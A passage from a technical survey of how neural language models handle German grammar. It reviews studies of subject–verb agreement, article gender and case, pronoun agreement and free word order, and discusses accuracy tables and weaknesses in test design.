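| Simple sentence | *Der Schriftsteller spricht* (The writer speaks) | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Short coordination | *Der Polizist schwimmt und lacht* (The policeman swims and laughs) | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Long coordination | *Die Bauern sprechen viele verschiedene Sprachen und sehen gern Fernsehprogramme* (The farmers speak many different languages and like watching TV programmes) | 76% | 96% | 100% |
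| Across a prepositional phrase | *Der Lehrer neben den Ministern lacht* (The teacher next to the ministers laughs) | 63% | 89% | 95% |
| Across a subject relative clause | *Der Kunde, der die Architekten hasst, ist klein* (The customer who hates the architects is short) | 60% | 94% | 73% |
| Across an object relative clause | *Der Senator, den die Tänzer mögen, spricht* (The senator whom the dancers like speaks) | 55% | 81% | 93% |
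| Inside an object relative clause | *Die Polizisten, die der Bruder hasst, sind alt* (The policemen whom the brother hates are old) | 89% | 74% | – |

The German LSTMs beat the English ones by 20 points or more in every construction that puts another noun between the subject and the tested verb. Mueller and colleagues first suggest that case marking on the articles explains this, but the Russian results show that case marking alone is not enough. Russian marks case on its nouns and also puts commas around relative clauses, yet the Russian LSTMs scored only 60 percent across an object relative clause. In German, a few very common words carry most of the case marking. Because these LSTMs treat every word form as a separate unit, they get constant training on *den* but little on each case form of a Russian noun. This would explain the difference, though the study did not test it. German accuracy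 across object relative clauses also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the German average is less stable than it looks.

The German LSTMs scored only 74 percent on agreement inside an object relative clause, lower than the corresponding English score, although the verb directly follows its subject and the item should be easy. Word order is a likely reason. English distinguishes "whom the brother hates" from "who hate the brother" by word order, but German puts the verb last in both: *die der Bruder hasst* and *die den Bruder hassen*. The noun just before the verb is the subject in the first clause and the object in the second, and apart from the verb, only *der* and *den* show which is which. Agreeing with the nearest noun is therefore an unreliable rule in German relative clauses, even when that noun is the subject.

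Multilingual BERT did well on German overall, but its accuracy was surprisingly low across subject relative clauses (73 percent, against 93 percent across object relative clauses). The LSTMs showed the expected pattern, with 94 percent on subject relatives and 81 percent on object relatives. Subject relatives should be easier because a model could copy the number of the first verb. In *Der Kunde, der die Architekten hasst, ist klein*, both verbs are singular because both agree with *Kunde*. In *Der Senator, den die Tänzer mögen, spricht*, copying gives the wrong answer. Multilingual BERT's scores cover fewer items, because a pair had to be dropped when either verb was missing from the vocabulary. About half of the subject-relative pairs remained, and none remained for the test of agreement inside an object relative clause. Still, the reversal suggests that constructions should not be ranked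 by difficulty on the basis of one model.

Training on several languages together didn't help the LSTMs. A model trained on all five languages had five times as much training text, but it averaged 81 percent accuracy in German, compared with 90 percent for the German-only models. Accuracy on long coordination fell from 96 to 73 percent.

### Twelve German verb tests

Zaczynska and colleagues also translated the English tests and added several constructions that English lacks. They compared two German models. The stronger is a BERT model from the Bavarian State Library, trained on 16 gigabytes of German text. They call it "GBERT large", but it is the size of BERT's smaller "base" version. The weaker is a compressed model that was trained to imitate the stronger one on half as much data. Twelve of the fourteen tests concern verbs, and the other two concern reflexive pronouns, such as *mich*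 in *Ich bedanke mich* ("I say thank you").

| Test | Correct sentence | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | *Das Kind trinkt* (The child drinks) | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| In a *dass* clause | *Die Vertreter sagten, dass das Kind trinkt* (The representatives said that the child drinks) | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Inside an object relative clause | *Der Autor, den die Vertreter kennen, lacht* (verb tested: *kennen*) | 95.7% | 96.0% |
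| With an adjective | *Die wartenden Autoren lachen* (The waiting authors laugh) | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| With an extended modifier | *Die die Pflanze liebenden Autoren lachen* (The authors who love the plant laugh) | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen lacht* (The author beside the regions laughs) | 79.7% | 90.1% |
| Across a subject relative clause | *Der Autor, der die Architekten liebt, lacht* (The author who loves the architects laughs) | 69.2% | 99.0% |
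| Across an object relative clause | *Der Autor, den die Vertreter kennen, lacht* (verb tested: *lacht*) | 73.9% | 92.1% |
| Object in front | *Diese Romane empfahl der Autor* (The author recommended these novels) | 73.0% | 79.9% |
| Short coordination | *Der Autor schwimmt und lacht* (The author swims and laughs) | 71.3% | 75.4% |
| Medium coordination | *Der Autor redet mit Menschen und lacht* (The author talks with people and laughs) | 48.1% | 61.9% |
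| Long coordination | *Der Autor redet mit Menschen und verfolgt die Fernsehprogramme* (The author talks with people and follows the TV programmes) | 51.7% | 59.4% |

In the first five tests, including the extended modifier test, the subject stands directly before its verb. German can put a phrase between an article and its noun, so the extended modifier sentence reads literally "the the plant loving authors laugh". The extra noun, "plant", comes between the first *die* and *Autoren*, but *Autoren* is right next to *lachen*, so a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would get it right. The 95.8 percent shows that the model can handle the extra noun, but it is not evidence of long-range verb agreement.

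The prepositional phrase and the two relative clauses separate the subject from the verb, and the stronger model scored between 90 and 99 percent on them. A model could pass all three by agreeing with the first noun, but that rule fails in the *dass* clause, where the stronger model scored 98.9 percent. So neither the nearest-noun rule nor the first-noun rule can explain its results. A single sentence can exclude both rules if the subject is the second of three nouns. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) uses this pattern in English, with one prepositional phrase before the subject and another between the subject and the verb.

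Across a prepositional phrase, the stronger model was right 86.7 percent of the time when both nouns were singular and 83.3 percent when a singular subject had a plural distractor. For plural subjects, it scored 94.3 percent with a plural distractor and 95.9 percent with a singular one. Attraction therefore lowered accuracy by about three points at most, and a mild preference for plural verbs accounts for more of the errors. Attraction was clearer across an object relative clause. The model scored only 74.8 percent when a singular subject had a plural noun in the clause, as in *Der Autor, den die Vertreter kennen, lacht*, but about 94 to 96 percent on the other three combinations.

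After a subject relative clause, the weaker model chose the correct verb for almost every plural subject but for only about 40 percent of singular ones, whether the intervening noun was singular or plural. Its average accuracy of 69.2 percent mostly reflects a bias toward plural verbs in that position.

### An object in front of the verb

*Diese Romane empfahl der Autor* ("The author recommended these novels") reverses the usual order of subject and object, so the reader has to identify the subject from its case. *Diese Romane* could be the subject or the object, because *diese* is the plural form for both nominative and accusative. *Autor* is masculine, so *der* can only be nominative here, which makes *der Autor* the subject and requires the singular *empfahl*.

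\**Diese Romane empfahlen der Autor* is ungrammatical, but changing *der* to *den* makes it a correct sentence with an odd meaning, "These novels recommended the author". To reject the first version, a model has to connect the form of the article, the gender of the noun and the number of the verb. BERT can do this in principle, because its input includes the words on both sides of the verb.

The stronger model's average of 79.9 percent makes this test look easier than it is. It scored 97.5 percent when both nouns were singular (*Diesen Roman empfahl der Autor*), but in those sentences the verb is singular whichever noun is the subject. It scored 67.6 percent with a singular subject and a plural object, as in the original example, and 73.3 percent with a plural subject and a singular object (*Diesen Roman empfahlen die Autoren*). The test has no items with two plural nouns because Zaczynska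 and colleagues excluded sentences whose subject and object both look the same in the nominative and accusative.

They conclude that moving the object to the front causes no major problems. However, when the two nouns differ in number, the model was right only about 70 percent of the time. That is still better than always agreeing with the noun before the verb, which would get every one of these items wrong. But the model may have relied on meaning instead of case, because authors recommend things and novels usually do not. A sentence such as *Die Lehrer kennt der Autor* ("The author knows the teachers") would remove this cue, since teachers can know authors as easily as authors can know teachers.

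### Why did coordination fail?

In a coordination, one subject has two verbs joined by *und*, and both must agree with it. The stronger German model did poorly when the second verb was the one tested, and almost all of its errors involved plural subjects:

| Coordination | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Short, no noun in between | 96.7% | 54.2% |
| Medium, one distractor | 95.8% | 27.9% |
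| Long, two distractors | 100% | 18.8% |

In long coordinations, the model nearly always preferred the singular verb. Always choosing the singular, whatever the subject, would score 50 percent, so the reported 59.4 percent is very close to the score for ignoring the subject. If an item counted only when the model got both the singular and plural versions right, the score would be at most about 19 percent.

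Attraction cannot be the cause. Accuracy in the long test was only 21.7 percent even when the subject and the distractors were all plural, so there was no singular noun for the verb to wrongly agree with.

Zaczynska and colleagues note that English BERT did well on long coordinations and suggest that the construction may be particularly hard for BERT models in German. The CLAMS results make this unlikely. Multilingual BERT got all 300 remaining German pairs right, and the German LSTMs scored 96 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the models and sentences are different, but the CLAMS results show that a language model can learn German coordination.

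The scoring rule is a more likely suspect. The German study didn't hide the verb, so the result may partly reflect how easily the model copies *verfolgt* and *verfolgen*. The published formula is odd as well. For a sentence S of T word pieces, it gives the score as

(1/T) × Σᵢ [ −f(i) + log Σⱼ exp f(j) ]

where f(i) is the model's raw score for the piece at position i, and both sums run over the positions in the sentence. The usual cross-entropy, which the study says it uses, has a different second sum. It runs over every entry in the vocabulary at position i, and so compares the actual word with all the words that could have stood there. The printed version compares it with the other words in the same sentence. This may be only a misprint. If the program did the same, the results are not based on word probabilities in the normal sense.

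Even so, scoring can't be the whole explanation. Scored by the same rule, the model got all the plural subjects right in simple sentences, so it has no general preference for singular verbs. The position after *und* or the particular verbs in these items must also matter. Hiding the second verb and comparing its two forms, as Goldberg did for English, would be an easy way to find out how much the scoring contributes.

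The small vocabulary adds to the uncertainty. Each cell of the coordination tests contains 120 sentences built from a handful of verbs, so one awkward verb can affect a large share of the items. This can distort scores even on simple sentences. The stronger model failed on 4 of the 39 simple sentences with a singular subject, which makes sentences like *Das Kind trinkt* look harder than sentences with a relative clause. Differences of a few points between the tests therefore mean very little. The gap between singular and plural subjects in coordinations is far too large to dismiss, but a few verbs may still account for it.

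### Depth and distance

A relative clause inside the subject puts more words between the subject noun and the verb, and it also adds a level of structure. The number of such levels is the embedding depth. If a model does worse on sentences with a relative clause, either the added distance or the added depth could be responsible. If only distance matters, the model may just be losing track of earlier words. If depth matters even when distance is held constant, the model's behaviour depends on more than the number of intervening words.

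Researchers therefore need to vary depth and distance separately, as in these three sentences:

- *Der Autor neben den Häusern lacht.* ("The author beside the houses laughs.") Three words separate subject and verb, and there is no clause between them.
- *Der Autor neben den vielen schönen alten Häusern lacht.* ("The author beside the many beautiful old houses laughs.") Six words, still no clause.
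- *Der Autor, den die drei alten Vertreter kennen, lacht.* ("The author whom the three old representatives know laughs.") Six words and a clause.

All three sentences have exactly one plural distractor. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of distance, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of depth as far as possible, given that a clause also brings its own subject and verb.

The results suggest that distance by itself matters little. The 2016 LSTM handled gaps of up to 15 words as long as they contained no nouns, and Jumelet and colleagues found no harmful effect of distance in data from 101 languages. The evidence on depth is weaker. The 2016 error rate tripled when a relative clause was present, but relative clauses also tend to be longer than prepositional phrases. The German tests offer a fairer comparison, because the prepositional phrase in *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen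 lacht* has three words and the object relative clause in *Der Autor, den die Vertreter kennen, lacht* has four. The stronger German BERT scored 90.1 percent on the first type and 92.1 percent on the second, so the extra level of embedding did not visibly lower its accuracy on average. The German LSTMs in CLAMS fell from 89 to 81 percent on the corresponding tests, but their scores varied by about that much between training runs.

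Webelhuth's *Do German-trained LLMs track grammatical relationships?* describes an experiment that varies depth and distance independently within the same sentence frame, to separate their effects, and measures surprisal on minimal pairs. The seven models range from 66 million to 8 billion parameters and include masked and left-to-right models. Verb agreement is one of six phenomena, alongside dative case and the meaning restrictions that verbs place on their subjects and objects. Webelhuth also balanced word frequency and checked how each model splits words into pieces, which addresses two weaknesses of the 2020 tests. The workshop abstract does not report results.

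### Scores of newer models

Larger models have since come close to perfect scores on broad tests of verb agreement. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models in 2025. On the languages with the most text on the web, which include German, Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) averaged 98.0 percent and Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion) averaged 97.8 percent. The version of Gemma trained further for chat averaged 94.4 percent. Across all the models, this further training reduced accuracy by about three points.

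These averages are weak evidence of how models handle the hardest constructions. The test sentences come from treebanks, where most subjects are close to their verbs. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which uses the German part of the test, describes verb agreement there as "a local morphosyntactic phenomenon". That slightly understates the test's range, because Jumelet and colleagues deliberately selected sentences with varied distances and attractors. But if sentences like *Der Autor, den die Vertreter kennen, lacht* are rare enough in the test, a model could fail on many of them and still score 98 percent overall.

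Constructed items are still useful for this reason. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses German ones of the familiar type, with *neben dem Schrank* ("next to the cupboard") between subject and verb. In the 2025 results for Gemma and Llama, an intervening noun whose number differed from the subject's still reduced the margin by which the models preferred the correct verb.

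## Gender and case on German articles, adjectives and pronouns

A German verb shows only the number and person of its subject. Articles, adjectives and pronouns also show gender and case, so to get them right a model must have learned the gender of each noun and the case each verb or preposition requires. These dependencies are mostly shorter than those between verbs and their subjects. An article is rarely more than a few words from its noun, although a pronoun can refer to a noun in an earlier sentence.

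Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, asked whether a network can learn these dependencies from text that doesn't mark word boundaries. They trained networks to predict German Wikipedia text letter by letter. The text, about 819 million words, was in lower case with all spaces removed, so *der sehr rote Baum* ("the very red tree") became *dersehrrotebaum*.

### Three tests on text without spaces

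One of these character-level networks was an LSTM. The other was a simple recurrent network, which also carries information from letter to letter but lacks the gates that help an LSTM retain it. For comparison, Hahn and Baroni trained a word-level LSTM with a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. They also used an n-gram baseline that counts how often the exact phrase follows each candidate article in the training text.

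| Test | Correct example | Choice | Items | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the article | *der sehr rote Baum* (the very red tree) | *der*, *die* or *das* | 4,581 nouns | 33% |
| Case of the article | *des sehr roten Baums* (of the very red tree) | *dem* or *des* | 4,509 nouns | 50% |
| Case after *mit* | *mit der sehr roten* (with the very red one) | *rote* or *roten* | 1,629 sentences | 50% |

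Each version's score is the product of its letters' probabilities, so longer versions tend to score lower. All versions have the same number of letters in the first two tests, but in the third the correct version has one more letter, which puts the character-level networks at a disadvantage.

### *Der*, *die* or *das*

In the gender test, the article and the noun are either adjacent or separated by an adjective (*rote*), an adverb and an adjective (*sehr rote*), or two adverbs and an adjective (*sehr extrem rote*). After a definite article in the nominative singular, the adjective ends in *-e* for all three genders, so only the noun shows which article is right. The program that supplied the adjectives' base forms sometimes failed to remove the ending *-r*, as in *roter*, which can mark the masculine, so Hahn and Baroni excluded every adjective ending in *-r*. They also excluded adjectives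 that occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 9,742.

The nouns are 49.3 percent feminine, so a model that always chose *die* would get nearly half of the items right. Averaging accuracy across the three genders lowers its score to 33 percent.

A model that reads text letter by letter also has to work out where the noun ends. After *Baum*, the text could continue with *wolle* to make *Baumwolle* ("cotton"), which is feminine and needs *die*. Full stops around each phrase mark where the noun ends. The German LSTM seems to track word boundaries, since the activity of one of its units has a correlation of 0.69 with the ends of words.

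When the noun came right after the article, the n-gram baseline did about as well as the character-level LSTM, since most nouns often appear directly after their article in Wikipedia. With one adjective in between, the baseline fell to 33 percent, while the LSTM could still track the gender. The simple recurrent network did worse than the baseline when the article and noun were adjacent, and fell to chance as more words came between them. The word-level LSTM did best, but Hahn and Baroni tested it only on items whose words were all in its vocabulary, which lacked three quarters of the adjectives. This made its test easier, though probably not by much, because the character-level networks scored only slightly higher on the same reduced set.

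Syncretism makes the adjacent items ambiguous. *Der Blume* is wrong as a nominative, but it is the correct dative and genitive of *die Blume* ("the flower"), so a model's preference for *der Blume* when the phrase contains nothing else is not necessarily a gender error. An adjective removes the ambiguity, because the dative and genitive would be *der roten Blume*, and \**der rote Blume* is wrong in every case. The items with intervening words are therefore a better test of gender, as well as a harder one.

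### *Dem* or *des*

With a masculine or neuter noun, *dem* is always dative and *des* is always genitive. The adjective ends in *-en* after both, so only the noun's ending shows which article is correct, as in *dem sehr roten Baum* and *des sehr roten Baums*. Hahn and Baroni used only nouns whose dative and genitive forms clearly differ.

The character-level LSTM's accuracy stayed well above 80 percent even with three intervening words, and came close to the word-level model's as the distance grew. The n-gram baseline again did well on adjacent words and was at chance otherwise. The simple recurrent network was above chance with one or two intervening words, but its accuracy fell considerably with distance.

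This task may require less grammar than the gender test. Both *des* and the genitive of these nouns end in *-s*, so a network could pass by learning that a noun some way after *des* usually ends in *s*. It would still have to recognise the noun and find its end in text without spaces, but it would not need a general notion of case.

Hahn and Baroni also tested whether their character-level LSTM learned more than spelling, though this test concerns number. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from a network's internal states, to tell singular from plural nouns, using nouns that form the plural with *-n*, *-s* or *-e*. On new nouns of these types, the probe was right 71.5 percent of the time. On nouns that form the plural only by a vowel change, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apple", "apples"), it was right 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent for a network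 that had only learned to spell isolated words and 50 percent by chance. So the LSTM weakly represents plural number in a way that doesn't depend on a particular ending.

### The dative after *mit*

The third test concerns government. Hahn and Baroni took treebank sentences containing a *mit* phrase and replaced it with a phrase such as *mit der sehr roten*. They put up to three adverbs before the adjective (*sehr extrem unglaublich*, "very extremely incredibly").

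Syncretism helps the test here because *der* is both the dative feminine and the nominative masculine article, while the adjective differs. *Der rote* is nominative, and *der roten* can be dative. The article and the adverbs therefore allow either ending, and only *mit* shows that it must be *roten*. The rest of the sentence is kept, as in *Die Figur hat mit der roten gespielt und meistens gewonnen* ("The character played with the red one and usually won"), because without it *mit* might be an adverb, as in *Ich war mit der erste, der hier war* ("I was among the first to get here"), where the nominative is correct.

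A model could still prefer *roten* because it is the more common form. As a control, Hahn and Baroni removed everything up to and including *mit*, leaving *der roten gespielt und meistens gewonnen*, and ran the same comparison. If a model does better on the full sentence than on this fragment, word frequency alone can't explain its success.

Every model except the n-gram baseline did better with the full sentence. The character-level LSTM slightly outperformed the word-level one, and neither lost accuracy as adverbs were added. The simple recurrent network's accuracy started low and fell below chance with more adverbs. The extra letter in *roten* may explain the below-chance result, since a network that no longer retained information about *mit* would tend to favour the shorter form.

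Cutting the sentence removes *mit* but also makes *der* the first word, which weakens the control. A text that begins with *der* probably begins with a subject, which favours *rote*, so some of the difference could come from the new beginning. A paired design would avoid this. In *dass der sehr rote gewonnen hat* ("that the very red one won"), the article and adverb are the same but the ending has to be *-e*. A model that chose *rote* here and *roten* after *mit* would be using the earlier word.

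The test also covers only one preposition, *mit*, which always takes the dative. Some prepositions, such as *in*, take the accusative for movement and the dative for location, so "into the house" is *in das Haus* and "in the house" is *in dem Haus*. A model could handle *mit* by learning a fixed association between the preposition and an ending, which would not work for *in*.

### Italian

Hahn and Baroni ran similar tests in Italian, where the accuracies were high. Chance is 50 percent in all three.

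| Italian test | Correct example | Character-level LSTM | Simple recurrent network | Word-level LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun, gender | *il congeniale candidato* (the congenial candidate) | 93.1% | 79.2% | 97.4% |
| Article and adjective, gender | *il meno alieno* (the less alien one) | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Article and adjective, number | *la meno aliena* (the less alien one, feminine) | 99.0% | 84.5% | 100.0% |

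The first result is the most informative because it rests on 15,005 pairs, and Hahn and Baroni excluded every combination of adjective and noun that occurred in the training text, so the network could not have memorised the phrase. The other two tests have only 88 and 99 pairs, all with very common adverbs. Italian is easier than German in one respect, because the endings of these nouns show their gender (*candidato*, *candidata*). Nothing about the form of *Baum* shows that it is masculine, so a model has to learn that from the words that accompany it.

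### How much structure these tests require

The failure of the n-gram baseline shows that the LSTMs did not rely on exact phrases they had read before. But this baseline is easy to beat, because it counts only exact phrases and has to guess when it has not seen one. The adjectives come at random from a list of nearly ten thousand, so few phrases like *sehr rote Baum* can have occurred even once. A program that counted how often *der* occurs two or three words before *Baum*, whatever stands in between, would probably do much better, even though it would have no representation of phrases.

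The contrast between the two character-level networks is consistent with a difference in memory, with the simple recurrent network losing information over a few words and the LSTM keeping it. However, the simple network's weakness in grammar may partly reflect unfinished training, because Hahn and Baroni stopped all training after 72 hours, and the simple network was still the worse predictor of German text overall.

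All three dependencies stay inside one noun phrase or prepositional phrase and span at most a few words. None of the items contains a distractor, as Hahn and Baroni point out. *Der sehr rote Baum* has one article and one noun, so a model only has to store a feature until the noun or adjective arrives, without matching several articles to several nouns. Doing this is an achievement for a network without a word list, but it is weak evidence of hierarchical structure.

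A harder German item of the same kind is *der die Pflanze liebende Autor* ("the author who loves the plant"), where two articles come before *Autor* and the nearer one belongs to *Pflanze*. A model that matched each noun with the closest article would choose \**die die Pflanze liebende Autor*. Zaczynska's group built sentences with such modifiers but tested only the verb.

### Agreement and government in other tests

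Translation models provide evidence from real sentences, since they also assign probabilities to German text, given an English original. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (2016) took human translations, changed the gender of a singular definite article at random, and checked whether the model still assigned a higher probability to the original. The full test set has about 97,000 pairs, including other kinds of error, and records the distance between the agreeing words. The English text doesn't indicate the gender of a German noun, so the model must have learned it to choose the right article.

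By 2019 strong systems had nearly solved this task. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) reports that one of them scored 99.7 percent on agreement within the noun phrase when humans had written the correct translations, and 100 percent when a machine had. On the "hypercorrect genitive", the same system scored 94.2 percent with human translations and 100 percent with machine ones. This linguistic term refers to a genitive after a preposition that requires the dative in standard German, as in *entgegen des Rates* instead of *entgegen dem Rat* ("contrary to the advice"). The lower score may reflect German usage as much as the model's ability, because many German speakers write this genitive and the training text is bound to contain it.

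Tests of the two German BERT models from the previous section give a little evidence on whether models learn the case a verb requires. The verb *sich bedanken* ("to say thank you") takes an accusative reflexive pronoun, so *Ich bedanke mich* is correct and \**Ich bedanke mir*, with the dative, is not. On 648 such sentences, Zaczynska and colleagues found that the weaker model was 85.3 percent accurate and the stronger one 96.9 percent. A second test, with 1,737 sentences, changed the person of the pronoun, as in \**Ich bedanke sich*. The weaker model scored 48.8 percent, no better than guessing, and the stronger one scored 87.2 percent.

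Person was surprisingly harder than case, even though the verb form *bedanke* already points to "I" and stands right next to the pronoun. The models may have favoured *sich* because it is far more common than *mich* in written German. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the models could see the pronoun while scoring it. Because the words are so close together, the results provide little evidence about long-range dependencies.

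More recent work on Ukrainian, which also has three genders and marks case on its nouns, suggests that such dependencies can still be harder than verb agreement. On average, the 19 models in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* scored 95.1 percent on verbs and their subjects, 86.9 percent on adjectives and their nouns, and 76.8 percent on the case that a verb requires. The case score comes from only 60 pairs, all with verbs that take a different case from their Russian counterparts, so models trained on much more Russian than Ukrainian may be applying the Russian rule. The adjective score is stronger evidence because it comes from 300 pairs, and two native speakers agreed on every pair they checked.

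Current models can also do badly on sentences that experts design to expose their weaknesses. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences in 30 languages, including German, whose correctness depends on grammatical features English lacks, and kept the hardest. More than 50 models judged whether each sentence was correct. The best model's judgments had a correlation of 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences. Because the sentences were chosen for their difficulty, these results are compatible with high scores on ordinary phrases, but they show that a score of 99 percent on article agreement doesn't imply near-perfect command of German grammar.

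### Pronouns

A German pronoun takes its gender from the noun it refers to, and the two can be far apart. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested this agreement with 60 occupations on four masked models of up to 340 million parameters and three left-to-right models with 8 or 70 billion. A typical item is *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends"). The feminine *Tierärztin* calls for *sie* ("she").

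Each model chose among four pronouns: *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she"), and the neopronouns *xier* and *en*, recently coined to be gender-neutral. Each noun had four matching forms, such as these for "veterinarian": masculine *der Tierarzt*, feminine *die Tierärztin*, and gender-neutral *dier Tierarzt\*in* and *de Tierarzte*. The test covers all four cases, but the options for each gap share the same case, so it measures only gender.

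On the 240 sentences without further context, the models were nearly perfect with masculine and feminine nouns. With gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose a neopronoun, even though Mewes and colleagues accepted either of two. German speakers have not settled which neopronoun goes with which noun, and the forms are rare in ordinary text, so this is not a failure of agreement in the usual sense. When an earlier sentence used the neopronoun for the same person, the models could repeat it.

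*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports a very different result for a German model, which strongly preferred masculine expressions for people mentioned earlier, whatever the gender of the first phrase. The two findings are compatible if that preference appears mainly where grammar leaves the choice open. Together they show that good agreement on one set of sentences does not guarantee that a model will track gender in others.

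Nouns for people also make it hard to tell whether a model is using grammatical gender or meaning. *Tierärztin* ("female vet") is grammatically feminine and means a woman, so a model could choose *sie* from the meaning alone. Nouns for things would avoid this problem. In *Der Löffel ist sauber, weil er neu ist* ("The spoon is clean because it is new"), the grammatical gender of *Löffel* is the only reason to use *er*.

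### When another person comes in between

Mewes and colleagues then added an introductory sentence, such as *Die Tierärztin benötigte Kaffee, weil sie sehr früh aufgestanden war* ("The vet needed coffee because she had got up very early"). They inserted up to five sentences about a second person with a different pronoun before the test sentence. Accuracy fell sharply, averaging 66.5 percent for *er*, 63.2 for *sie*, 66.7 for *xier* and 23.5 for *en* across zero to five inserted sentences. Since *er* and *sie* were nearly perfect with no inserted sentence, their accuracy with at least one must have been roughly 55 to 60 percent. Three German speakers filled the gaps in 600 items without a mistake.

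The score for *en* stayed at about 23 percent when Mewes and colleagues paired the pronoun with the other gender-neutral noun form, so the low score did not depend on the noun. Unlike *xier*, the letters *en* have many other uses in German, such as ending infinitives, and they suspect that the model confuses the pronoun with these.

Most errors repeated the second person's pronoun. With one inserted sentence, such repetitions made up 86 percent of the smaller German BERT's errors and 72 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's. Llama's share rose to 84 percent with five inserted sentences. The masked models made this error most often with one or two inserted sentences and partly recovered with more, while the left-to-right models generally got worse as sentences were added.

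The design of the items suggests that the models make errors because the other pronoun interferes, not because they forget the gender of a distant noun. The test sentence names the vet again, so *Die Tierärztin* is only two words away from the gap however many sentences come before. The same models had no trouble with that sentence on its own. This interference resembles attraction in verb agreement.

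Some of these errors may be grammatical. If the inserted sentence is about a male owner, *der Besitzer*, then *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass er an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* is correct German, with *er* referring to the owner. The human participants chose *sie*, but their instructions told them that every item had exactly one solution. A language model gets no such instruction, and some of the probability it gives to *er* may reflect this reading. The items without context are therefore better evidence on agreement, while the items that mention another person mainly measure how well a model tracks which person the pronoun refers to.

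## Case marking and free word order in German clauses

The tests in the previous section mostly involve only one phrase. Case also works across a whole clause, letting German speakers reorder the phrases without changing who does what.

### Three phrases in any order

German subordinate clauses put the verb last, so the subject, direct object and indirect object all come before it, and the grammar allows them in any order. Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019) built a test on this fact in *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*. One of their sentences is *Er wollte uns sagen, dass der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt* ("He wanted to tell us that the soldier writes the officer a letter"). The subordinate clause keeps its meaning when reordered as *dass dem Offizier der Soldat einen Brief schreibt* or *dass einen Brief dem Offizier der Soldat schreibt*, though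 hardly anyone would use the second order.

With three phrases, the clause needs exactly one nominative, one dative and one accusative. A model cannot check this by position. After *der Soldat*, the next phrase may be dative or accusative but not nominative, and after *dem Offizier* it may be nominative or accusative but not dative. What can follow depends on which cases have already appeared, wherever they stood. Rochereau and colleagues therefore made ungrammatical versions by using one case twice:

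- \**dass der Soldat der Offizier einen Brief schreibt* (two nominatives, no dative)
- \**dass der Soldat den Offizier einen Brief schreibt* (two accusatives, no dative)
- \**dass der Soldat dem Offizier einem Brief schreibt* (two datives, no accusative)

Every phrase in these clauses is well formed on its own. The error lies only in the combination.

Rochereau and colleagues started from 50 such sentences, or templates, and systematically varied each one to produce what they call a minimal variation set. Three nouns can stand in 6 orders, and for each order there are 27 ways to give every noun one of three cases. In 6 of these, each case occurs once. In 18, one case occurs twice and another is missing. The test leaves out the other 3, which put all the nouns in the same case. Each template therefore yields 6 × 6 = 36 sentences that count as acceptable and 6 × 18 = 108 that count as unacceptable,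 so the 50 templates yield 7,200 sentences in all.

Because every noun appears in every case and every position, a model can't do well just by assigning high probability to *einen Brief* or to sentences that begin with the soldier. But this design also makes many of the acceptable sentences nonsense, such as "the letter writes the soldier to the officer". Two of the three nouns refer to people and the third usually refers to a thing, which is the subject or the recipient in two thirds of the acceptable sentences.

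All the nouns are masculine and singular, since only these have a different article for each of the three cases (*der*, *den*, *dem*). The published examples include *dem Soldat*, but standard German requires *dem Soldaten*, because *Soldat* belongs to a small class of masculine nouns that take an ending outside the nominative. Adding the ending would cause a different problem, because *den Soldaten* is also the dative plural. The "double accusative" *dass der Offizier den Soldaten einen Brief schreibt* would then be grammatical, with the officer writing to several soldiers, so nouns of this class make poor test items with or without the ending.

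### Scoring a whole set of sentences

When a set contains several acceptable and several unacceptable sentences, a single comparison is not enough, so Rochereau and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the proportion of acceptable–unacceptable pairs in which the acceptable sentence has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the unacceptable sentences tend to score higher.

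For their main results, they compare each acceptable sentence with the six unacceptable ones that differ from it in the case of one noun. Suppose a model gives the original clause a log probability of −40 and the six others these invented scores:

| Clause | Doubled case | Score | Below −40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *der Soldat der Offizier einen Brief schreibt* | nominative | −38 | no |
| *der Soldat dem Offizier ein Brief schreibt* | nominative | −41 | yes |
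| *der Soldat den Offizier einen Brief schreibt* | accusative | −42 | yes |
| *den Soldaten dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt* | accusative | −44 | yes |
| *der Soldat dem Offizier einem Brief schreibt* | dative | −45 | yes |
| *dem Soldaten dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt* | dative | −47 | yes |

Five of the six score lower, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. For the doubled nominatives alone, it is 1/2. Because each comparison has one acceptable sentence, an average AUC of 0.83 means that the model scores the acceptable sentence higher in 83 percent of minimal pairs, so these numbers can be compared with the accuracies in earlier sections.

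### Frequent cases and the LSTM's errors

The LSTM in this study is the word-level model that Hahn and Baroni had trained on German Wikipedia. The two transformers are a German BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Rochereau and colleagues scored both by pseudo-log-likelihood. They also asked people in German-speaking countries to rate how natural each sentence sounded, and averaged three ratings per sentence. The unigram baseline uses only the frequency of each word, and the bigram baseline predicts each word from the one before it.

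| Doubled case | People | Unigram | Bigram | LSTM | DistilBERT | BERT |
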